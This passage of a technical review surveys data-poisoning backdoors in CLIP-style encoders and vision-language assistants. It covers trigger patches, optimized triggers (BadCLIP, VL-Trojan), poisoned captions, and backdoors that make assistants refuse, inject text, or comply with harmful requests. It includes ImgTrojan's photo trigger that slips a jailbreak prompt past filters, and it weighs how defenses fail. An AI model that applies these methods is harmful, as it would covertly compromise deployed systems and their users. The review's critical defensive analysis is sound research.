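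The standard patch covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, about 0.5% of its area. With 75 patched images (0.0025% of the training set), a 2-by-2 patch did not work, a 4-by-4 patch began to work, and a 16-by-16 patch worked significantly better. Larger patches were not clearly better, and a 32-by-32 patch may have been slightly worse.

The best patch placement depended on the number of poisoned images. With 75 poisoned images, a patch that was always in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions gave nearly zero. Above about 300 images, random placement was far more effective. A patch in a fixed place is presumably easier to learn from a few examples, because the model only has to recognize it in one corner. Random placement takes more examples because the model has to recognize the patch anywhere, but the attacker could then put it anywhere in a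 test image without weakening the effect.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked at 1 million parameters, was inconsistent at 5 million (with a z-score of 5.4 in one model and 0.3 in another), and worked every time at 30 million. Current image encoders are much larger and may also be vulnerable, but results from three small model sizes can't safely be extrapolated that far.

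### Does the count matter, or the share?

Carlini and Terzis tested whether adding clean data dilutes the poison by keeping the number of patched images fixed and training on subsets of CC3M of different sizes. With 300 patched images, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75 patched images, it kept its strength in datasets of up to one million pairs and weakened in larger ones.

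| Training pairs | 75 patched images | 300 patched images |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Strong (0.15%) | Strong (0.6%) |
| 1 million | Strong (0.0075%) | Strong (0.03%) |
| 2 million | Weaker (0.00375%) | Strong (0.015%) |
| 3 million | Weaker (0.0025%) | Strong (0.01%) |

Carlini and Terzis conclude that once a dataset contains enough poisoned pairs, adding clean pairs does not weaken the attack. This is plausible because each pass through CLIP's training data includes every poisoned pair once, however many clean pairs there are, and a badly matched pair's effect on the weights does not depend on the size of the dataset. Clean pairs could undo what the model learns from the poisoned pairs only by contradicting it, and hardly any clean images contain the patch.

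But the table also fits a rule that the attack needs a share of about 0.005%. Every strong result has a share of at least 0.0075%, and both weak ones have a share below 0.004%. To tell the two rules apart, someone would have to put 300 patched images into a dataset of 8 million pairs or more and see whether the backdoor survived.

Other image-text results are mixed. Yao and colleagues kept the share of poisoned pairs fixed while growing the dataset to a million pairs, so the number of poisoned pairs grew too. Success rose quickly and then leveled off, which we would not expect if only the share mattered. But in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks, 15 poisoned pairs in YFCC did no better than 3 in CC3M, and perhaps worse. This may be due more to the kind of data in YFCC than to its size. When Yao and colleagues used a million pairs from each dataset, backdoors triggered by a word or sentence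 needed up to 250 poisoned pairs on YFCC to match the success of 50 to 75 on CC3M. They attribute the difference to YFCC's noisier data.

The clearest evidence that a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed share of the training data, comes from text-only language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 did not. A minimum share cannot explain this result, because the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, while 100 would be about 0.0014% of the smallest model's.

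Two studies of fine-tuning language models disagree on whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when almost half the data was poison, and success became common at about 1,000. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which used Gemma 3 models, found that the share determined the outcome, since 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. Defenders can reasonably assume that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, but this does not hold for every attack.

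### A test on 400 million pairs

Carlini and colleagues ran the largest of these image-text experiments to test split-view poisoning on LAION-400M, which is more than 100 times larger than CC3M.

They chose ten ImageNet labels, such as "apple", and for each label found 1,000 pairs whose captions contained the word and whose images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced each label's 1,000 images with a single unrelated image and left the captions alone, which changed 0.00025% of the dataset per label. An attacker would not need to write varied captions, because different people had already written them for different pictures.

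The researchers aimed a second set of ten attacks at the safety filter of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts and blocks the image if it is too close to any of them. The researchers chose ten harmless images and substituted each one for 1,000 images whose captions LAION had marked as unsafe. An attacker could use this method to make a filter block a particular harmless image.

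To save money, the researchers ran all 20 attacks in one training run, replacing about 20,000 images in total (0.005% of the dataset). They trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B-32 image encoder for 32 epochs. Six of the ten images got the attacker's label. The false unsafe flag worked for 90% of the images according to the paper's appendix, and for "above 90%" according to its main text. The flag is presumably easier because the image only has to come close enough to one concept on the list, while the attacker's label has to score higher than 999 others.

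Ten images and one model give only a rough estimate. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Carlini and colleagues tested only one poison count, 1,000, so the experiment does not show how much poison is necessary. It also does not show whether success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the dataset, since both were higher than in the attack with 3 pairs in 3 million.

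### What nobody has tested at present scale

LAION-400M is about as large as the original CLIP dataset but small by current standards. CommonPool has 12.8 billion pairs, so 300 patched images would be about 0.000002% of it. None of the experiments above planted a patch backdoor by poisoning a pretraining dataset of more than 3 million pairs. Bansal and colleagues did backdoor a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs, but they did it by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data, which is easier for an attacker.

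The number of passes through the data could matter as much as the number of poisoned pairs. The CLIP experiments trained on each poisoned pair between 10 and 64 times, while training on billions of pairs may involve far fewer repetitions. Souly and colleagues suggest that a language model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns a backdoor. If the same is true of CLIP, 300 patched images used 30 times each would correspond to 9,000 images used once, and an attack on a single-pass training run would need many more poisoned pairs than the published attacks used. Current encoders are larger, which might make the attack easier and partly offset this increase.

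These researchers also added their poisoned pairs directly to the training set, so the published counts exclude any pairs that a curator's filters would have removed.

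## Optimized triggers and caption-only attacks on contrastive models

Attacks that pair a fixed patch with a mismatched caption have two weaknesses. A person or a CLIP model can detect the mismatch by comparing the image with its caption, as when a street scene is captioned as a banana. And a defender who suspects that a trained model is backdoored can often remove most of the backdoor by briefly fine-tuning the model on clean image-caption pairs.

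Liang, Zhu and colleagues measured the second weakness in their paper *BadCLIP* (2024). They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, pretrained on 400 million pairs, using 500,000 pairs from CC3M, 1,500 (0.3%) of them poisoned. A fixed patch made the model answer "banana" 96.34% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs cut that rate to 64.52%. CleanCLIP, a repair method that also trains each encoder separately, cut it to 17.13%.

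Clean fine-tuning can work against the backdoor even though the clean pairs contain no patches and so never contradict it directly. Liang and colleagues argue that the model initially has little association between an arbitrary patch and bananas, so its weights have to change noticeably to connect the two. Clean fine-tuning pulls the weights back toward their old values, and nothing in the clean data preserves the new connection. They conclude that a lasting backdoor should change the weights as little as possible, and that the poisoned pairs should resemble clean pairs of the target class in the model's embedding space.

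### BadCLIP: a trigger that starts near the target

BadCLIP gets both properties by designing the patch before any poisoning takes place. The attacker freezes a clean CLIP model and adjusts the pixels of a small patch (16 by 16 pixels) to reduce two losses. The first is CLIP's own loss, computed as if banana captions were the right captions for the patched images. The second compares image embeddings,

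$$\max\big(0,\;d(\text{patched},\text{banana})-d(\text{patched},\text{other})+\eta\big),$$

where d is a distance, "banana" is a real photo of a banana, "other" is an unaltered photo of something else, and η is a margin. This loss reaches zero once the patched image is closer to the banana than to the other photo by at least η.

The model then has little left to learn from the poisoned data, since patched images already lie near the banana captions. Clean fine-tuning also corrects little, because it keeps real banana photos close to banana captions, and the patched images near those photos tend to stay there too.

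With the same 1,500 poisoned pairs, BadCLIP succeeded 98.81% of the time, hardly better than the fixed patch. But it survived repair better, still succeeding 92.50% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 89.60% after CleanCLIP. Both losses contributed. After CleanCLIP, the success rate was 74.47% for a trigger built with only the text loss, 65.24% with only the image loss, and 87.56% with both. Poisoning equal shares of banana-like images, images very unlike bananas and random images raised the rate by the remaining two points, to 89.60%.

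The image loss may also help explain why, in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, a patch sometimes fooled the zero-shot classifier but not a linear probe on the same encoder. A probe learns from images alone, so moving patched images toward banana *text* doesn't necessarily move them into the region the probe classifies as banana. In Liang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the fixed patch fooled the probe 0.18% of the time and BadCLIP 99.14%. The follow-up paper reports only 76.00% for BadCLIP on what appears to be the same test, so the exact figure is doubtful, but either figure is far higher than the fixed patch's.

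The main results do not report the attack success rate on the clean model. A patch optimized against a clean model might fool that model without any poisoning, so it is unclear how much of the 98.81% depends on the poisoned pairs.

BadCLIP does little to fix the first weakness for a human reader. It takes its captions from real descriptions of bananas, which avoids repeating one sentence 1,500 times, but a patched photo of a dog still has a caption about a banana. The patch reduces the mismatch only by CLIP's measure, by raising the similarity between the image and the caption.

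### BadCLIP++: subtler captions and a QR-style patch

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also tries to hide the mismatch between image and caption. It inserts a phrase about the target at a random point in the original caption instead of replacing the whole caption. For example, "a dog running on the sand" might become "a dog running a photo of a banana on the sand". Part of the caption still fits the picture, so a program that scores image-text similarity is less likely to flag the pair. The trigger is a small black-and-white pattern like a QR code, placed at random in the image. QR codes are common on posters and packaging, so a viewer has less reason to find one strange.

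The mixed captions weaken the attack considerably, since most of the text now describes the real picture. Much of the method compensates for this. The attacker optimizes the pattern so that all images containing it have similar embeddings, with their center near that of real banana images. The attacker also uses a greedy search to choose which pairs to poison, repeatedly adding the pair whose mixed caption brings the average of the chosen captions closest to the average banana description.

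These steps change only the data, but two more require control of training. The first adds a loss that pulls each triggered image toward its poisoned caption. The second, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary performance. The table shows the results as Liang and colleagues added the steps one by one, again with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000 (0.3%) and the pretrained ResNet-50 CLIP.

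| Step added | Control needed | ASR before repair | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (2024), for comparison | Data | 98.81% | 89.60% |
| Mixed captions | Data | 63.22% | 23.95% |
| Cluster center near real banana images | Data | 84.30% | 55.08% |
| Tighter cluster of triggered images | Data | 91.82% | 66.23% |
| Greedy choice of pairs | Data | 98.92% | 81.13% |
| Extra loss on poisoned pairs | Training | 99.99% | 99.98% |
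| Elastic weight consolidation | Training | 99.99% | 99.98% |

A data-level attacker therefore gets 81.13% after CleanCLIP, which is worse than the older BadCLIP because the captions are subtler. The near-perfect persistence comes from the extra loss, which only someone who trains the model and then gives it to others can use.

The most effective captions were also less stealthy than claimed, because a person reading them would probably notice the spliced-in text. Without the greedy choice of pairs, random insertion had a success rate of 91.82% before repair, compared with 79.56% when a language model rewrote each caption to mention a banana fluently. Working the banana into the sentence as a grammatical aside gave 0.53%.

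### Does clean fine-tuning support the backdoor?

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean fine-tuning should not remove such a backdoor. Let u be the arrow from the average embedding of other images to the average embedding of real banana images, and Δ the arrow from there to the average triggered image. The proof treats u as the direction in which clean training pulls and u + Δ as the direction in which the backdoor objective pulls. Then

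$$u\cdot(u+\Delta)\;\ge\;\|u\|\,\big(\|u\|-\|\Delta\|\big),$$

which is positive whenever triggered images are closer to the bananas than the other images are. Training that separates bananas from everything else then also separates triggered images from everything else.

However, training changes embeddings only through the weights. To extend the result to weight updates, the proof needs the stricter condition $\|u\|>\kappa\|\Delta\|$, where κ measures how unevenly weight changes affect different directions in the embedding space. κ equals 1 only if they affect all directions equally, and it may be very large in a real network.

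If the condition holds, the effect of one clean training step of size η on the backdoor's loss has the bound

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\;\le\;-\eta\,g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}+\tfrac12\,\kappa_{\text{bd}}\,\eta^2\,\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2,$$

where the g's are the gradients of the two losses and $\kappa_{\text{bd}}$ bounds the curvature of the backdoor loss. When the gradients point in similar directions and the step is small enough, the first term outweighs the second and the backdoor loss cannot rise. The two training-level steps are meant to keep the curvature low and the weights within the region where the bound applies. The guarantee covers one small step there, while the repair runs in the paper took roughly 15,600 steps each (ten passes through 100,000 pairs in batches of 64).

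The researchers also measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. It averaged 0.035 and was positive in 75% of batches. After CleanCLIP, it averaged 0.045 and was positive in 92%. The gradients are thus slightly aligned but nearly perpendicular, which suggests that clean fine-tuning mostly leaves the backdoor alone rather than supporting it. For the original BadCLIP, the average cosine was about −0.001, yet the attack still succeeded 89.60% of the time after CleanCLIP. A shared gradient direction is therefore probably only a small part of why these backdoors last.

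### The 19 defenses

The tables in BadCLIP++ show a success rate above 99.90% under only four defenses, not the 19 claimed in its abstract. Eleven of the 19 are detectors or filters, which the researchers scored by how much they detected, not by the attack's success after using them. Two of the three data filters caught more than half of the poisoned pairs. The other eight defenses repair the model or change how it trains. Four of these left the success rate above 99.90%, and three left it between 96.32% and 98.67%. The last, SafeCLIP, cut it to 0.37%, but clean accuracy fell to about 15% (and to about 21% even for a model with no poison).

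Even with these corrections, seven of the eight defenses failed almost completely against an attacker who controlled training. The result is weaker evidence about poisoned web data, because the results after repair are for the full attack, including the two training-level steps.

### Attacks through the text

These attacks put the trigger in the image and treat the caption as a label. A search engine built on CLIP instead takes a text query, embeds it with the text encoder, and returns the images with the closest embeddings. Yang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, tested whether poisoned image-caption pairs could corrupt such a search. Their attacker does not control training or know the model's architecture.

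They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP (ViT-B/32) on two datasets. In the first, which had roughly 156,000 image-caption pairs from Flickr and PASCAL, they used 125 poisoned pairs (0.08%) that matched captions about sheep with a single photo of an airplane. That photo then appeared in the top five results for 92.8% of new queries about sheep, compared with 3.2% for randomly chosen queries. A harder version linked sheep captions to airplanes in general and was tested on airplane photos the model had never seen. One of these photos reached the top five for 86.4% of queries.

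The attack was weaker on the second dataset, COCO, where 1,420 of about 590,000 pairs (0.24%) were poisoned to make queries about boats return dogs. A chosen dog photo ranked in the top ten for 78.4% of queries but first for only 1.6%. For unseen dog photos, the figures were 51.6% and 1.2%.

Yang and colleagues also asked whether images or text are more vulnerable, and found that poisoning affects both encoders in different ways. This fits contrastive training, where a mismatched pair shifts both embeddings at once. A defense that inspects or repairs only the image encoder could therefore miss part of the damage.

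### ToxicTextCLIP: choosing and rewriting captions

These attacks used captions more or less as the attacker found them. Yao and colleagues argue that this wastes some of the poison's effect, because a caption describes a background as well as a subject. If an attacker wants a model to treat a dog photo as a basketball, the caption "a basketball left on a beach at sunset" pulls the photo partly toward beaches and sunsets. A caption about a basketball in a gym pulls it more toward basketball, because the gym also suggests basketball.

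ToxicTextCLIP first selects captions that mention the target class, ranking them by how close their backgrounds are to the class in CLIP's embedding space. To find a caption's background, it tries deleting different small groups of words and keeps the remaining text that best matches the caption's original image while least resembling the class name.

Good captions are scarce for many classes, so a second step generates more. It takes the embedding of a selected caption, adds some of the embedding of that caption's original image, and uses a text decoder to turn the result into new sentences. It then keeps the sentences that share the fewest words with one another. The two steps can repeat with the new captions.

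The headline figure of 95.83% comes from the CC3M test described earlier, in which 23 of 24 target images got the attacker's label. Yang and colleagues' method, which uses captions straight from the data, succeeded on 15 of 24 (62.50%). Leaving out either the selection or the rewriting lowered the newer method's count from 23 to 20 or 21. The advantage over the older method looks real, but with so few images, the contribution of each step is uncertain.

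For a backdoor, the attacker reverses the arrangement. The poisoned images all show the target class, here boats, while their captions describe other things and end with a trigger. The trigger is the only thing the captions have in common, just as the patch is the only thing the images share in a patch attack. The researchers then appended the trigger to captions from COCO and counted how often the top result was a boat (Hit@1).

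Hit@1 was 92.66% when the trigger was a rare string of letters and 100 pairs (0.01%) were poisoned. It was 98.68% when the trigger was a polite sentence asking for high-quality results. That attack used 50 boat images, or 250 pairs (0.025%) if each image again had five captions. Random captions with the same triggers gave 72.13% and 64.41%, respectively. A clean model gave 0.38%, so there is little doubt that the poison caused the effect. An ordinary user might well type a sentence like the second trigger, and the attacker would then not need to supply it.

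Yao and colleagues also say the attack bypasses three defenses, which is too strong. Under SafeCLIP, for example, Hit@1 fell to 29.72% for the word trigger and 60.96% for the sentence trigger. The paper calls the captions stealthy because they have lower perplexity under a language model than real web captions, but this measures fluency. The poison is still dirty-label, because a fluent sentence about basketball does not describe a photo of a dog.

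### Concepts as triggers

An attacker can also avoid a suspicious patch by adding nothing to the image. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao et al., 2025) uses as its trigger a concept that some images already contain, such as water or an engine. A program scores every training image for the concept, and the attacker changes the labels of the top 1%. Fine-tuning CLIP-based classifiers on this data gave success rates of up to 100% on CIFAR-10 (500 of 50,000 images relabeled), 96.4% on CIFAR-100 (also 500 of 50,000) and 93.6% on Tiny ImageNet (1,000 of 100,000). The paper assumes that the attacker fully controls training, though relabeling requires only access to the data. These are small, labeled classification datasets, so the results do not show that the attack works in contrastive pretraining. Some results are also hard to interpret. In one CIFAR-10 test, "airplane" was both the trigger concept and the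 target class, so a model could score well by classifying airplanes correctly.

### Does the attacker need a similar model?

BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ optimize their triggers on a copy of the model that the victim then fine-tunes. Somebody poisoning web data usually won't know which model that will be. To test whether the attack works on other models, Liang and colleagues (2026) built poisoned pairs with the ResNet-50 CLIP and used them on different models, without the training-level steps. In linear-probe tests, BadCLIP++ succeeded 98.74% of the time on a CLIP with a different image encoder (ViT-B/32), and between 76.92% and 86.11% of the time on three models from other families. The fixed patch succeeded 0.05% of the time on the ViT-B/32 and at most 51.43% on the others. The attacker apparently needs some public model of the same general kind, but not the victim's own.

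Yao and colleagues used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to prepare captions for ResNet-50 models that they then trained from scratch on a million pairs. This is much closer to what a data-level attacker faces than the BadCLIP experiments, which all start from models that already recognize bananas. A trigger placed near bananas in one trained model has no such position in an untrained network. It might acquire one during training, since different models often learn similar features, but the BadCLIP experiments do not test this.

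Optimized triggers also do not clearly reduce the amount of poison an attacker needs. Liang and colleagues (2024) tested 75 to 3,000 poisoned pairs among 500,000, and attack success rose with the count until it peaked at 1,500. Carlini and Terzis, and also Bansal and colleagues, had already used plain patches to backdoor models trained from scratch, with 300 to 1,500 poisoned images among 3 million. The main benefit of optimizing the trigger is that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning.

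## Backdoors planted during visual instruction tuning

A backdoor can also enter a model during fine-tuning. Visual instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so a few hundred poisoned examples can make up a noticeable share of the training set. Writing good instruction data by hand is slow, so many developers download it or generate it with another model, which gives a data-level attacker a chance to insert poisoned examples.

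### How a poisoned triple works

Take a photo of a bird, the question "What color is its belly?" and the answer "brown". To poison this triple, an attacker adds a trigger to the photo or the question and replaces the answer, for instance with a refusal. (The trigger can also be a real object or a meaning, and some poison for assistants needs no trigger at all.) Let $D_c$ be the set of clean triples (I, x, y) and $D_b$ the set of poisoned ones (I′, x′, y′). Fine-tuning then minimizes

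$$-\sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_c}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{(I',x',y')\in D_b}\sum_{t}\log p(y'_t\mid y'_{<t},x',I').$$

The clean part of this loss falls when the model answers ordinary inputs correctly, and the poisoned part falls when the model gives the attacker's response to inputs with the trigger. λ is 1 unless the attacker controls training.

Poisoned examples may make up only 1% of the training data, but the clean examples contain no triggers and so do little to counteract them. The model can lower its loss on both by answering normally unless the trigger is present. This works only if the trainable parts of the model can detect the trigger. If they can barely distinguish a photo with the trigger from the original, training pushes the model toward two different answers for almost the same input, and the model learns the clean answer because clean examples far outnumber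 poisoned ones.

### Five behaviors in two assistants

*BackdoorVLM* compares 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Three put the trigger in the instruction, five in the image and four in both. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 clean examples (captions, questions about images and dialogues) and about 200 poisoned ones, or roughly 1%. They trained the language model and the projector for two passes through the data and kept the image encoder frozen. The benchmark covers five behaviors.

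| Behavior | What the model does when it meets the trigger | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Refuses to answer, whatever the question | The response is exactly the attacker's refusal sentence |
| Malicious injection | Answers normally, then adds the attacker's text | The response ends with that text |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | The response opens with the agreeing phrase used in the poison |
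| Concept substitution | Calls one thing by another's name in an otherwise fluent answer | The response has "banana" in place of "car" |
| Perceptual hijack | Answers as if the user had submitted a different picture | The response mentions the main subject of that picture, the Mona Lisa |

The next table gives attack success rates for three simple triggers: a made-up word in the instruction, a 30-by-30-pixel patch of random noise at a random place in the image, and a cartoon blended faintly over the whole image. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for LLaVA and the second for Qwen.

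| Behavior | Word, 200 examples | Patch, 200 examples | Blended picture, 200 examples | Patch, 1,000 examples (5%), LLaVA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100.0% / 99.9% | 0.0% / 5.2% | 97.3% / 64.3% | 99.0% |
| Malicious injection | 100.0% / 100.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 98.3% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7% / 100.0% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 99.7% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0% / 77.5% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 71.7% |
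| Perceptual hijack | 98.4% / 99.0% | 0.6% / 3.0% | 93.8% / 72.2% | 65.4% |

The word triggered four of the five behaviors almost every time. Concept substitution was harder, presumably because the model has to change one word depending on what the picture shows, instead of producing a stock response.

With 200 examples, the patch mostly failed. On LLaVA, the jailbreak rate with the patch was 32.3%, below the clean model's 35.6%. The patch may have had some effect on Qwen, since the clean model complied with only 7.5% of the harmful requests, but the poisoned model also complied with 15.4% without the patch.

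To make the model respond only to the trigger word, the researchers who designed the jailbreak attack had also added harmful requests without the word, followed by refusals. The poisoned LLaVA then complied with none of the harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have rated it safer than the original.

A trigger that covers the whole image can still be hard to learn. With 200 poisoned examples, a faint wave pattern over the entire picture made LLaVA refuse 0% of the time, compared with 98.8% with 1,000 examples. The blended trigger was a well-known cartoon character, which an encoder trained on web images probably represents much more distinctly than stripes or noise.

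*BackdoorVLM*'s 200 poisoned examples are close in number to the 300 patched images in Carlini and Terzis's CLIP backdoor, though their share of the training data is a hundred times higher (1% instead of 0.01%). But the patched images appeared 9,000 times over CLIP's 30 training passes, while *BackdoorVLM*'s poisoned examples appeared only 400 times over two passes. With up to five passes, the patch's success rate rose quickly for behaviors that mainly concern the text of the response, but the patch stayed unreliable for those that depend on the picture. Placing the patch at random probably also lowered the success rate, as it did for CLIP when few images were poisoned. The near-zero results thus come from a short training run with few poisoned examples and do not show that assistants resist patches.

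### Making a patch visible to a frozen encoder

An attacker who can add only a few examples can instead design a patch that the encoder already reacts to strongly. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang et al., 2024) did this for OpenFlamingo, an open assistant whose instruction tuning trains only the modules connecting the CLIP image encoder to the language model and keeps both of those frozen. An ordinary patch barely changes the encoder's output, so the connecting modules get almost the same features for a patched image as for the original.

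Write f and g for CLIP's image and text encoders, $x_i$ for a clean image, $\hat x_i$ for the same image with the patch, and $y_i$ for its correct description. Before any poisoning, the attacker trains a small network to generate a patch that minimizes

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(f(\hat x_i),f(x_i)\big)+\cos\big(f(\hat x_i),g(y_i)\big)\Big]-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(f(\hat x_i),f(\hat x_{i+1})\big),$$

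where α and β set the weight of each part. The terms with α push a patched image away from the original and from its description, and the term with β pulls patched images toward one another. The result is a tight cluster of patched images, well apart from the clean ones. The connecting modules then only have to attach the attacker's response to that cluster.

Like VL-Trojan, BadCLIP optimizes a patch against a frozen encoder, but it moves the embeddings of patched images toward those of real photos of the target. VL-Trojan can move them to any distinctive region because the poisoned responses supply the target. Its patch has no built-in link to "banana", the target word in the experiments, so the attack's success must come almost entirely from the poisoned examples.

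With 116 poisoned examples among roughly 23,000 (0.5%), the optimized patch made OpenFlamingo mention a banana in 99.94% of COCO captions, compared with 37.30% for a plain patch. The full attack, which also puts a short text trigger in the instruction, still succeeded more than 80% of the time with 23 examples (0.1%), where plain patches had almost no effect. Separating patched images from clean ones contributed most to the attack's success. On the 3-billion-parameter model with 0.25% of examples poisoned (about 58), the success rate was 88.96% with separation alone, 16.64% with clustering alone, and 96.68% with both.

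To optimize the patch, the attacker needs the weights of the victim's image encoder. When Liang and colleagues built the patch on other versions of CLIP, success with 116 examples fell to 1.10%, 0.68% and 64.62%. Many developers start from a public encoder, however, which makes the weights easier to get. Optimization also isn't strictly necessary. *BackdoorVLM* kept the encoder frozen too, and its plain patch succeeded with 1,000 examples. Optimizing the patch mainly reduces the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs.

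### Why the word wins when both triggers are present

Putting both a trigger word and a trigger patch in every poisoned example doesn't make a backdoor require both. An attacker might want that requirement so that the backdoor hardly ever activates by accident. *BackdoorVLM* trained LLaVA on about 200 such examples, and the model then refused 100% of the time with both triggers, 100% with the word alone and 0% with the patch alone. The results were the same with VL-Trojan's optimized triggers.

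The training loss probably explains this. In the poisoned data, the word and the patch predict the attacker's response equally well. But the word goes directly into the language model, which is being trained, while the patch gets there only as a small change in the features from a frozen encoder. The model therefore learns the word sooner. As with CLIP's loss, examples that the model already predicts well barely change the weights. Once the word alone makes the attacker's response nearly certain, the poisoned examples have little further effect, and the model never learns the patch.

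Results from longer training fit this account. LLaVA learned over several passes to refuse in response to a patch when the patch was the only trigger, but when training also included a trigger word, the patch alone had a success rate near 0% even after five passes. Concept substitution also fits, since the word alone lowers the loss less there and the image contributes more. In one combined attack on LLaVA, the success rate was 47.7% with the text trigger, 8.3% with the image trigger and 62.5% with both.

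To force the model to use both triggers, the researchers added two examples for each poisoned one, each with a single trigger and a normal response. With VL-Trojan's triggers, LLaVA then refused 98.8% of the time when both were present and 9.3% with the text alone. With the plain word and noise patch, the refusal rates were 81.7% and 79.1%, so the patch still had little effect. The model seems to learn the combination only if it can detect the patch easily.

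Text triggers may not be stronger than image triggers in every assistant. With about 58 poisoned examples, VL-Trojan's text trigger alone succeeded 0.96% of the time in OpenFlamingo, while its optimized image patch succeeded 96.68% of the time. OpenFlamingo's language model was frozen, which probably made the text trigger harder to learn.

### An ordinary photo that switches off refusals

*BackdoorVLM*'s jailbreak poison pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, which a developer might notice in the data. *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used poison that contains neither. It replaced the descriptions of some ordinary photos with a jailbreak prompt, a text that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, for example by asking it to play a role. During fine-tuning, the model learned to "describe" these photos by writing out the prompt.

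To use the backdoor, the attacker uploads one of the photos, asks for a description and then makes a harmful request. The model's description contains the jailbreak prompt, which the model then tends to follow. A filter that searches the user's messages for jailbreak prompts would miss it, because the model wrote it. The attack changes only the descriptions of particular photos in the training data, as in targeted poisoning, but each photo then works as a trigger for any harmful request.

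Tao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,198 image-description pairs. They tried two jailbreak prompts, one asking the model to act as its own opposite and one asking it to answer as a fictional character. They used ChatGPT to judge whether the responses were harmful, and Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, for comparison.

| Poisoned pairs | Opposite-role prompt, judged by ChatGPT | Opposite-role prompt, judged by Llama Guard | Fictional-character prompt, judged by ChatGPT |
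|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.01%) | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 (0.05%) | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% |
| 9 (0.1%) | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| 92 (1%) | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% |

ChatGPT judged that the model fine-tuned without any poison complied with 8.8% of the harmful requests, and that the original LLaVA complied with 21.6% (0.9% according to Llama Guard). One poisoned pair was therefore enough to make a large difference. This is plausible because the model only has to memorize a single image, as in targeted poisoning of CLIP.

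The single-pair result, however, holds for only one of the two prompts, and the judges disagree on whether more poisoned data makes the attack more effective. The test also favors the attack, because the researchers kept only harmful requests that at least one existing jailbreak method had already gotten the model to answer. The effect was much smaller on other models. LLaVA-1.5-13B with 9 poisoned pairs complied with 27.3% of requests after the opposite-role prompt and 22.2% after the other, compared with 10.6% for the original model. Qwen-VL-Chat, at a poisoning rate of 1%, complied with 23.1% and 30.1% respectively, compared with 11.3% for the original.

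Most of the effect depends on the model first writing out the prompt. When the attacker skipped the description and made the harmful request immediately, the success rate with 92 pairs fell from 83.5% to 20.3%.

The paper also overstates how easily this poison gets past a filter. It reports that 78% of poisoned pairs would pass a CLIP image-text similarity check, but the captions in that test had the photo's true description appended to the jailbreak prompt. Training on 92 such captions gave a success rate of only 17.1%.

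### What control over training adds

An attacker who controls training can change the loss as well as the data. Attackers usually change the loss to make the poisoned model's behavior less conspicuous, since simple data poisoning already achieves high success rates.

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) made BLIP-2, an older open assistant, insert a fixed text into otherwise accurate captions of triggered images. Ordinary training on such captions damages the rest of the sentence, and the model may repeat itself or write nonsense. TrojVLM therefore adds a second loss, which compares each predicted token with the correct one by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. On the caption dataset Flickr8k, removing this loss lowered the quality of captions for triggered images from 114.3 to 108.4 on CIDEr, a metric that compares captions with human ones, but left the attack's success rate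 at 97.9%.

TrojVLM's attacker has the original training data. A successor, VLOOD, works for someone who has only the finished model and some public data. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, trained BLIP-2 on 3,000 clean examples and 3,000 poisoned copies (50%). With the ordinary loss, the attacker's text appeared in 99.9% of captions for patched images, but also in 62.7% of captions for clean ones, which anyone would notice. VLOOD instead minimizes

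$$(1-\lambda)\,(L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{distill}})+\lambda\,(L_{\text{poison}}+L_{\text{embed}}).$$

$L_{\text{distill}}$ keeps the model's output on clean images close to that of the original model, and $L_{\text{embed}}$ keeps the words of a poisoned caption close to the intended ones. The training code adjusts λ during training to give more weight to whichever kind of data the model handles worse. The balance matters because adding only $L_{\text{distill}}$ to the ordinary loss eliminated the backdoor. With the full method, the attacker's text appeared in 99.9% of captions for patched images and in none for clean images.

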